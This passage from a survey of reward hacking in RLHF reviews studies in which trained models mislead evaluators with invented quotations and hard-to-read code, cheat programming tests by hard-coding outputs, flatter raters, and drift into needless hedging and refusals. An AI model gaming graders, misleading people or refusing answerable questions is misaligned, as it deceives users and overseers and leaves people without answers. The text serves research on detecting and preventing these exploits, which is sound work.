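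Fein and colleagues tested ordinary hedges instead of numbers. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and compared these with wrong answers stated directly. The hedge cut the accuracy of five reward models by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five scored the direct one higher.

Their correction uses the same activation method as for length, applied to the difference between hedged and direct answers. Afterwards the reward models accepted hedged correct answers more often. The preference for hedges was limited to questions where a reward model picked the wrong answer without any hedges present. Where it picked the right one, it still preferred the direct version. Average accuracy on a broad test stayed at 70.1%.

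The same method was less reliable with explicit confidence labels (low, medium or high). Fein and colleagues varied the strength of the correction and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the model could identify the right answer. A higher correlation means better calibration.

| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength | One and a half times |
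|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

At full strength, the correction doubled the correlation for one model and cut it by more than half for the other two. Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model in the experiment where a length penalty raised stated confidence, started with the best calibration and so could lose the most. When confidence carries information about correctness, removing the preference for confidence also removes that information. A developer can find the right strength only by testing on questions with known answers.

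### Whether the fix produces needless hedging

A flat penalty on confident wording would reward hedging on every question, including those the model can answer. Refusing would be the safest response, because a refusal asserts nothing that could sound overconfident. In the tone experiment by Hosking and colleagues, an instruction to sound cautious and uncertain raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The experiment used an instruction rather than training, but it suggests that a general push towards caution can leave users without answers. Human ratings would partly offset this push, since the raters disliked refusals more than any other error.

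The results from the trained models are milder. With the corrections by Leng and colleagues, accuracy and scores on two tests of general chat ability stayed about the same or improved. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10, the two corrected versions of Llama 3 scored 8.05 and 7.87, against 8.00 for ordinary RLHF. Widespread refusals should have lowered these results, but often adding "I may be wrong" to correct answers might not have, and the tests did not count such phrases.

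Sample answers in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) show how hedging can pass for an improvement. The paper proposes a modified form of RLHF that does not target confidence. Asked what percentage of the brain people use, a model with standard training answered about 2%, which is false. One model trained with the modified method declined to answer, and another replied that an exact figure was difficult to give because it varies. The paper marks this last reply as a good answer. It avoids the false figure, but the user still doesn't learn that people use practically all of their brain. These selected examples show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often.

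To measure needless hedging, a developer would compare matched models, one with the correction and one without, and count hedges and refusals only on questions that the uncorrected model gets right. An increase on those questions would be overcorrection, because the correction is meant to add hedging where the uncorrected model is wrong.

### Training that made errors harder to catch

The best-known experiment on exploits of ignorance is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models with seven billion parameters on two tasks where the researchers knew the right answers and the raters did not.

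In the reading task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage but hardly had time to read it all. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

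For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly rely on a few simple tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, about 34 on average.

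The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
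| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, made errors more convincing. The evaluators had not become careless either, since they used the full three minutes for reading in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

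The trained models backed up wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen quotations and argued for them more consistently. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its mistake was easy to spot.

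These models are small and old by current standards, and the result depended heavily on the time limits. Someone with an hour to read the passage would miss fewer errors, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the time. The programming reward was also incomplete by design. The experiment shows that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to mislead people under these conditions, but not how common this is in deployed assistants.

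*Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied subtler ways to mislead, measuring how much each one harmed people's decisions after they consulted an assistant in a marketplace task. Before RLHF, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with selected truths, were about equally harmful. After RLHF, paltering did more harm, while vague "weasel words" did less. A rater who checked every sentence of a paltering answer might find nothing false, so even a ranking that rewards factual accuracy could fail to penalize it.

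If complaints stop after developers correct several visible habits, the exploits may be gone, or the remaining ones may be those that raters don't know enough to notice. Developers who spot-check answers have blind spots too, as Wen and colleagues point out, so they could mistake a model that still has such exploits for an improved one.

### Written rubrics and stronger judges

If exploits keep recurring because the rater misses certain errors, a better rater might end them. One popular approach gives a language model judge, called a verifier, a rubric for each question, which lists criteria such as "mentions the maximum daily dose". The verifier marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

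Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model this way on medical and science questions. They used either a weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but their grades played no part in training. To measure exploitation, the researchers looked only at criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit:

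$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight in the rubric. $N$ is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion now but did not 25 training steps earlier, and $J$ is 1 if all three outside judges reject it.

With the weak verifier, the share of new credits that were unsound rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Part of such a rise can come from real progress slowing. If sound new credits fall from 61 to 21 while unsound ones stay at 39, the unsound share still rises from 39% to 65%. But the policy did eventually get worse. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450.

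The strong verifier did much better. Its exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. A better rater can therefore keep exploitation from becoming dominant, at least in runs of this length. Each configuration had only one training run, and the outside judges may miss the same errors as the verifiers.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 unsound credits by type of error. In 36.0% of cases the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, in 34.6% it credited something the answer had not stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a loose match. These shares hardly changed during training or between verifiers, though the weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes. That fits the finite view better than the open-ended one, since the policy exploited the same weaknesses more instead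 of finding new ones. However, the categories are broad, and "a loose match" could cover many different tricks.

Another problem, which came from the rubrics, remained even with the strong verifier. On medical questions, the three outside judges preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

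The judges could evidently see these faults, because they reported them when asked for an overall opinion. But the rubrics hardly covered them, with about 90% of the weight on things an answer should contain and less than 9% on things it should avoid or get right. A model can satisfy such a rubric by adding more material, so length came back as an exploit with a new rater, and this didn't require the rater to be biased toward long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is hard to fix because listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it can mislead.

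Moonshot, a Chinese developer, wrote some prohibitions into the rubrics for its Kimi K2 model. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) explains that one copy of the model compared pairs of answers written by another copy. DigitalOcean, a cloud computing company, lists two of the rules: no praise at the start of an answer, and no justification. Both address exploits that appeal to a judge's taste, which the judge can recognise once it has the rule.

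The rule against justification might also favour a confident tone. An answer that explains its reservations is commenting on itself, so a strict judge could rate it below one that only states its claim. A judge that is a copy of the writer is also likely to make the same factual errors. Moonshot addressed part of this by using tasks with checkable answers to keep improving the judge during training. It is uncertain how much that helps with claims that nobody can check.

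A stronger judge may only hide the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on AI judges, describes an experiment in which policies exploited every judge that did not reason before scoring, whatever its size. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with the "gold" judge that stood in for true quality, but they had learned to fool that judge too. They reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing test. Changing the rater may also do little to stop reward-seeking, a learned tendency to do whatever the grader seems likely to reward, because it isn't tied to one rater's biases.

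### A critic for the judge

Another option is to keep the weak judge and give it help. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition-style maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and the judge was the smaller Flash Lite. The judge decided whether each solution's final answer was right. Training used only these verdicts, and the researchers kept the real answers for measurement.

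When the judge worked alone, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to correctness. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic that argued against each solution and earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solution lost. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a policy trained on the real answers. More importantly, accuracy did not drop after the peak, which matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

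A critic can help a judge catch more errors, including ones nobody specified in advance, because it points to the specific step that fails. Making the judge weaker sped up the exploitation, but an extra round of argument compensated. Maths may be an easy case, because once a critic points out a mistake, the judge can often confirm it even if they could not have found it alone. Confirming a mistake is harder when the claim depends on facts the judge doesn't know.

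The critic also brought back an old exploit. In early runs its objections kept getting longer, and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this with a single-bias fix, a penalty on critiques above a limit of at most 150 words. This kept the game balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

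## Fixes that do not name the bias

Some developers still correct for length bias alone. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe published in September, includes a length penalty. If exploits recur because developers remove biases one at a time, methods that remove many at once, including biases nobody has identified, should make recurrence less common. Researchers have tried several such methods, but few have checked afterwards for new exploits.

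### Making style uninformative

A reward model normally compares two answers to the same question, so it can often predict the winner from length or bold type without using the question. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds training examples in which this shortcut fails. Some pair an answer to the question with one written for a different question and label the on-topic answer the winner, even if the other is longer or more neatly formatted. In others, neither answer was written for the question, and the label is a tie.

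The training set began with about 700,000 comparisons and grew to 2.4 million by adding only examples that an ordinary reward model got clearly wrong. The longer answer won about 60% of the time in the original data, but in the new set winners were on average shorter than losers.

Liu and colleagues then used DPO to train one policy with each reward model. They included ODIN, an earlier method that gives length a separate output and corrects only for length. The win rates are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

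| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN (length only) | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 | 8.44 |

Most of RRM's improvement seems to come from removing length bias. ODIN achieved 15 of the 19 points that RRM gained in length-controlled win rate, and RRM's ordinary win rate rose by only two points. RRM beat ODIN by four points on length-controlled win rate and six on ordinary win rate, which is better evidence that it removed something besides length bias.

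Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner test by planting a bias. They put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the winning answers in the training data, trained RRM and an ordinary reward model on the result, and added the phrase at random to new candidate answers. In best-of-N sampling, RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. The method does not refer to that phrase, so RRM can weaken a bias its developers have never noticed.

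Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that the added examples remove any influence of features unrelated to the question. But a reward model could still learn to check which answer is on topic and, if both are, to prefer the longer one. That rule gets every added example right and still fits the original comparisons, so the labels do not rule it out. The shorter answers in the table suggest that RRM did not simply learn this rule.

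The method also can't correct for habits that depend on the question, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. Liu and colleagues did not measure sycophancy or confidence in the trained policies, so other exploits may have grown.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues), among the promising works in the survey of thirty fixes, starts from what makes an answer good instead. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a given question, such as accuracy or relevance, and rewrites answers to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. As in RRM, it also learns to rate two answers as tied when neither fits the question.

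This method, called CROME, needs a list of virtues but not a list of biases. It raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains on reasoning too. In best-of-N sampling, its advantage persisted as N grew, which is encouraging because rare exploits are more likely to turn up among many samples. But the method does not protect virtues missing from the list, and a list can be lopsided, like the medical rubrics in the previous section that gave little weight to errors.

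### Averaging several reward models

A reward model's mistakes depend partly on chance, such as the random numbers that set its initial parameters. Averaging several models should cancel the mistakes they don't share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training 25 reward models of each size for each task, starting from five separate pretraining runs. The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

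Averaging reward models helped on a summarising task with best-of-N sampling. Summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with the average of five reward models from one pretraining run, and to 90% with five from different pretraining runs.

A simple formula shows what averaging leaves behind. Suppose model $m$ gives an answer its true reward $r^\star$, plus an error $b$ that all the models share and an error $\varepsilon_m$ of its own:

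$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} r_m = r^\star + b + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\varepsilon_m$$

With five models and independent errors, the typical size of the last term falls by 55%. The shared error $b$ does not change, and even a small $b$ can lead to a strong habit, as in the egg example.

Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors in practice. In the human comparisons for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both winning and losing answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. On another task, summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, policies learned to write short summaries that left out numbers.

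More cautious ways of combining the scores do not solve this. For example, subtracting the spread of the scores penalises answers only when the models disagree, and they agreed on these answers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well for answers near the border between better and worse. Training moves the policy far from that border, where all the models extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction.

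The list result also shows that an inventory of biases compiled from comparison data can miss an exploit. The preferred responses contained no more lists than the rejected ones, so the data gave no sign of the exploit before training.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion, but they used a large reward model in place of human raters. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons, and also found that a judge trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble could miss a decline that an unrelated judge detected, presumably because the first judge made some of the same mistakes as the ensemble. Later work, which *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews, reduced the computation that ensembles need by sharing parts between models or averaging their parameters. Neither change would by itself remove an error that all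 the models share.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Another approach is to assume that the proxy reward is wrong in some unknown way and train for the worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng consider every possible true reward that has a given correlation $\rho$ with the proxy on the starting policy's behaviour, and train the policy to do as well as possible on whichever of these it scores lowest on.

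Let $P$ be the proxy reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting policy. Any reward in the set is $\rho P$ plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times some other quantity that is uncorrelated with $P$. The worst case makes that quantity as bad as possible for whatever the new policy does more often. The guaranteed reward is then

$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]^2}$$

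where $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting behaviour. The second square root contains only movement that the proxy does not account for.

In a hypothetical example, half of the starting model's answers look helpful ($P=1$) and half do not ($P=-1$), and half of each kind contain lists. If the policy always writes helpful-looking answers and still uses lists half the time, both $\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]$ and $\chi^2$ are 1. With $\rho=0.4$, the guaranteed reward is 0.4. If the policy also uses lists every time, $\chi^2$ rises to 3 and the guaranteed reward drops to −0.9. The guarantee drops even though lists do not affect the proxy, and without any developer having to suspect that lists are a problem.

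The method also penalizes good changes. If an answer that the starting model writes once in a million times becomes half of all answers, $\chi^2$ reaches about 250,000 and the penalty about 458, whether the new answer is an exploit or an excellent idea. For behaviour that the starting model never shows, the worst reward can be arbitrarily low, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The most relevant result comes from simulations of traffic and a pandemic, where the true reward included features missing from the proxy. In the traffic simulation, the proxy rewarded speed while the true reward depended on commuting time. Liu, Sun and Zheng calculated worst-case rewards using the missing features. The general method lost little reward, but a variant that assumed the reward was a weighted sum of known features did worse, so relying on an incomplete list of features weakened the protection.

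They did not repeat this test with language models. Their one language experiment used a small model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward, with no separate features to leave out. Averaging reward models helped little there, and the worst-case method had the better guarantee. But developers must choose $\rho$ without knowing how good their proxy is, and setting it too high makes the guarantee too optimistic.

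### Searching for exploits on purpose

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, Beigi and colleagues train one model, the Hacker, to find exploits and another, the Auditor, to catch them. The Hacker learns to write answers that get high scores from a fixed reward model and fool the Auditor, a classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations. The researchers then train an ordinary policy, multiplying each reward by the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine, raised to a power of 2 or 3.

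In one test, genuine answers and exploits got almost the same average reward, 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. Multiplying the reward by the square of the estimate keeps 79% of it for a typical genuine answer and 4% for a typical exploit.

With Llama 3.1, ordinary RLHF raised the rate at which the policy gave up correct answers under pressure from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the Auditor, the rate was 36.4%, and helpfulness scores were nearly the same as after ordinary RLHF. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's exploits was less effective, with a rate of 43.1%. Beigi and colleagues describe such retraining as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. Their result is consistent with that, but retraining may instead have removed less of the original bias. They do not report whether the policy found different exploits.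 The Auditor is also fixed while the policy trains, so a policy trained for longer might find a way around it too.

Their transfer experiments are more informative about unknown exploits. A Hacker trained only to cheat on programming tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs, gave up correct answers 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%. One trained only on sycophancy cheated on 28.3% of programming tasks, up from 4.2%. Learning one exploit can therefore make a Hacker more likely to use another that training never rewarded.

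Protection transferred as well. The table shows policies trained with Auditors that had seen different exploits.

| Auditor trained on | Correct answers given up | Answer length in tokens | Cheating on programming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Programming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

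An Auditor trained only on padding detected sycophancy almost as well as one trained on sycophancy. This favours the finite view, because it suggests that two exploits that look different to a reader leave similar traces in the reward model. In programming, however, Auditors trained on padding or sycophancy correctly ranked a cheating answer and a genuine one only 55 to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A detector may therefore work on one family of exploits and miss another. All three exploits were already known, so the experiment does not show how the Auditor would handle one that no researcher had described.

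### The case that the defect is bounded

The strongest argument that the problem is finite holds even if the number of possible biases is unlimited. Srivastava and colleagues assume that quality has a small number of dimensions, though irrelevant features may be numerous and unknown. If a reward model learns to respond only to the dimensions of quality, developers never need to list the irrelevant features. Srivastava and colleagues think training on changes in quality is mostly enough to protect against a much larger set of biases.

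New ratings could fix the exploits that remain. A policy exploits a reward model by writing answers unlike the ones raters have judged, so developers can collect ratings on those answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again, repeating the process each time the policy exploits new errors. A strong enough KL penalty also limits how far the policy can move from its starting model, so the reward model does not have to be right about every possible text.

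Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, cite a theorem from earlier work on models that change the data they later learn from. Under certain conditions, repeated retraining converges on a stable reward model, one that would come out the same if developers retrained it on the answers it encourages. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers.

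Wolf and colleagues note that RLHF does not generally meet this condition. Strong optimization can turn a small remaining error into a large change in behaviour, so the theorem does not guarantee that retraining will stabilise.

The bounded view still predicts that, if raters apply the same standard throughout, each round will lose less true quality than the last for the same amount of optimization, until almost no loss remains. Evidence against this view would be a loss that stayed just as large over several rounds and came from habits that the earlier ratings had not covered.

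### Four rounds of new ratings

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers repeatedly update the comparisons and reward models. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this process. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a reward model with seven billion parameters served as the rater, choosing between the answers. They trained a much smaller reward model (70 million parameters in the main experiments) on these choices and optimised the policy against it. The large model also supplied the true reward. They ran almost every version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

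Overoptimization fell from round to round. In the first round, the true reward fell sharply below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting model exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar divergences for all three ways of reusing the comparisons. The gap between proxy and true reward also narrowed, although most versions improved little after the third round. Some overoptimization remained in every version after the fourth.

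Those distances are extreme. Picking the best of 64 answers moves a policy by at most 3.2 on the same scale, according to a bound that Eisenstein and colleagues quote. The change from collapse to a positive reward therefore shows that iterated training is more robust under very heavy optimization, but milder training may not benefit as much.

Part of the improvement came from having more data, since training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. But training on only the newest 1,000 instructions also did far better than the first round, without using more comparisons. Fresh ratings of the policy's current outputs therefore seem to help even without additional data, as the bounded view predicts.

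The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by returning to the original policy every time. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimized again in the second round, and the average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A better reward model did not fix this, partly because the policy's answers had become less varied, which left training fewer alternatives to learn from. Someone who saw only that series of models might conclude that there was no end to the exploits.

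This is the most direct test of whether the supply of exploits shrinks, but its simulated rater leaves out much of the problem. A reward model can mispredict the rater, and the rater can misjudge real quality. The experiment can measure only the first error, because it defines better output as whatever the large model acting as the rater prefers. Rater exploits are impossible under that definition. If the large model scores padding or confident mistakes highly, a policy that produces more of them appears to improve.

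The simulated rater also applies the same standard in every round, unlike people, who get tired, disagree with each other and become harder to please. Wolf and colleagues measured the size of the gap but not the behaviors that produced it, so a smaller gap could mean that the policy exploited the same few weaknesses less, or that it kept finding new ones that did less harm.

### Retraining on discovered exploits

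In a more recent experiment on the habits themselves, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to reply to patients in counselling conversations, using a reward model that had learned from psychologists' preferences. The trained model's score on MindEval, a separate test in which language models play the patient and the judge, fell from a peak of 3.69 out of 6 to 3.37 at the end of training, while the reward kept rising. By then about 60% of its replies began with "Okay".

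Dynalize automates the search for biases. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and may add one new penalty. A second model then checks every answer for the penalized habits. With these penalties, the policy peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80. Dynalize still names each bias, though faster than people would, and it cannot act before a habit appears. For example, the share of replies starting with "Okay" grew as usual until a penalty covered it.

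Baldo and colleagues also tried two remedies that did not use penalties. One was training over several turns of conversation so that the reward model could detect when the policy was repeating itself. Quality still rose and then fell, and the policy showed some of the same behaviors as before.

The other remedy is a more direct test of the bounded view. Baldo and colleagues made about 15,000 comparisons in which an answer with none of the listed habits beat one with at least one, added these to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. They describe the habits in this second run as mostly different and conclude that a policy is likely to find new exploits even after developers correct the old ones.

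The published descriptions support a weaker conclusion. At least six of the fifteen habits in the second run closely match ones from the first, including restating what the patient said, lecturing about the reasons for a technique, and asking several questions at once, which has the same name in both lists. Some habits looked new, such as ending a conversation with a single word like "Night." Much of the first list concerned padding, so this extreme brevity may be a side effect of the correction. Each list comes from one run and small samples of answers, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

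The retraining was also a poor substitute for new human ratings, because no psychologist judged the added pairs. A language model detected the habits, and each winning answer had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new model could inherit preferences that nobody had yet identified. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons (78.48% and 78.61%), and Baldo and colleagues do not report whether the new one had stopped favouring the listed habits. The second decline therefore suggests that one round of extra examples is not enough, but it could be due to either old biases that survived the correction or new ones that replaced them.

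## How many biases are there to find

Baldo and colleagues' two lists of habits differ, but we can't tell from two lists whether a third would contain fewer new entries. To find out whether exploits are running out, researchers would have to measure how many distinct biases there are, how much reward a policy can gain from each, and how many new biases a given amount of search finds.

The number of biases may matter less than their size. Suppose, for illustration, that a reward model has infinitely many biases and the $k$-th largest is worth $1/k^2$ points of reward. Together they are worth about 1.64 points, and the ten largest account for 94% of that, so a developer who fixed those ten could reasonably stop. If the $k$-th largest is instead worth $1/k$, much would remain after those ten fixes, because the biases ranked 11 to 100 are worth about 2.3 points together, and so are those ranked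 101 to 1,000.

Even a small bias can matter if the KL penalty is weak, as in the egg example. The rate at which new biases are discovered is also hard to interpret, because a search that finds nothing new may have found them all or may be unable to detect the rest.

### An automated audit of one reward model

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for biases without a predefined list. They tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model from the length-penalty experiment. They chose 20 topics, such as Python debugging and conspiracy theories, and had language models write questions on each. Six open models answered the questions. Another language model was then given several answers to the same question, sorted by reward, and proposed features that were more common in the high-scoring ones.

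To test a proposed feature $A$, a language model edited answers to add it while changing as little else as possible. The strength of the bias is the average change in reward:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{with } A}) - r(x, y_{\text{without } A})\big]$$

A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also chose between the two versions. A feature counts as a bias if $R(A)$ is positive and the judge prefers the version with the feature less than half the time. The search kept the candidates that did best on both measures, used a language model to generate variations on them, and tested again. It tested about 320 candidates per topic over five rounds.

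Seventeen candidates from seven of the topics passed validation and a manual check. Ten of these, about one for every 640 candidates tested, were significant on new questions for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows five of the ten, with ranges across the three models that made the edits.

| Feature | Topic of the questions | Change in reward | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
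| Suggesting a mental health professional | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |
| Brief explanations in brackets | The model's consciousness | +1.47 to +2.16 | 26–39% |
| Uncited quotation from an official or agency | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| Triple spaces between words | Politics | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Claiming to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |

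The quotations were fabricated, since the events had never happened. Wang and colleagues then tested false but plausible details in general and found that they raised the reward by 2.52 points.

These effects are large compared with some familiar ones. On a broad mix of questions, bold type raised the same reward model's score by 0.39 and lists raised it by only 0.02. This counts against the idea that developers have already found all the largest biases. But the new biases may apply only to certain questions. Lists, for example, raised the score by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides.

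A broad test can easily miss such a bias. Triple spaces raised the average score on 13 of the 20 topics, by as much as 2.37 points for conspiracy theories, but lowered it by 3.68 points for workplace emails. The average effect across all 20 topics was only 0.07 points.

The search also found the bias toward extra spacing partly by luck. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling mistakes as a feature. Spelling mistakes lowered the reward, and so did the next variation, repeated words. The variation after that, extra spacing, raised it.

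To see what their method might miss, Wang and colleagues planted artificial preferences for headings, lists and openings such as "Sure". The first step of the search was more likely to find a planted preference when the sampled answers included a fair number with the feature and a fair number without it. They conclude that the audit probably missed no obvious, widespread bias but did not find everything.

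A policy may never exploit some of these biases, so the number of biases in a reward model can differ from the number of habits that training produces. None of the original answers that Wang and colleagues checked had triple spaces. If one answer in a million had them and gained 1.2 points, the exact solution would raise their share to 14% with $\beta = 0.1$ but only to 0.04% with $\beta = 0.2$. A real training run might never produce such an answer, and then the policy could not learn that triple spaces raise the score.

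The results may not carry over to other reward models either. *RewardExplainer* (2026) derived six candidate biases from 50 pairs of answers scored by a different reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open reward models and found significant differences in the values they favour.

### How much a short list explains

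Other researchers have tried to list what raters reward from their choices. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven sets of comparisons. For each set, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learned to describe the difference between two answers using a few of 32 features, about four per pair on average. A language model put each feature into words, and a regression estimated how that feature affected the raters' choices with length held constant.

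Movva and colleagues found that, when predicting raters' choices, the features achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% for Chatbot Arena votes but 30% for HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and safety. A short list of features can therefore explain most of what one group of raters rewards but much less of what another group rewards.

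Some items on such a list aren't exploits. In the Community Alignment dataset, direct and relevant answers won 36 percentage points more often, as they should. Answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 points less often, apparently because the topic had little to do with the questions. A reward model could learn from this to penalise the topic even where it matters. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, so their lists largely omit the errors that raters can't check.

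The number of features found depends on how finely the method divides them. The autoencoder found 24 distinct features in Community Alignment when it had room for 32, and 72 when it had room for 128. The larger sets of features did not predict choices any better across the seven datasets. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* (2025), which also uses sparse autoencoders, reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets.

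Findeis and colleagues (2025) use a language model instead of an autoencoder. In their method, *Inverse Constitutional AI*, they show the model individual comparisons and ask it for principles that could explain the choices, then group similar principles and keep the best. They test the resulting list, or "constitution", by measuring how well a language model that follows it can reproduce the raters' original choices.

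Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI by taking the top ten features from each for five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the raters' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed Chatbot Arena voters' preference for formatted answers. When they put both lists into one regression, 34 of their features and 21 of the other method's remained significant, so each method had found something that the other's top ten did not capture.

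Even a complete list of biases would not be enough to predict a rater's choice. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) argues that a flat list of principles is under-specified. A list with both "be concise" and "give examples", for instance, does not settle which matters more when an example makes the answer longer. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into readable rubrics.

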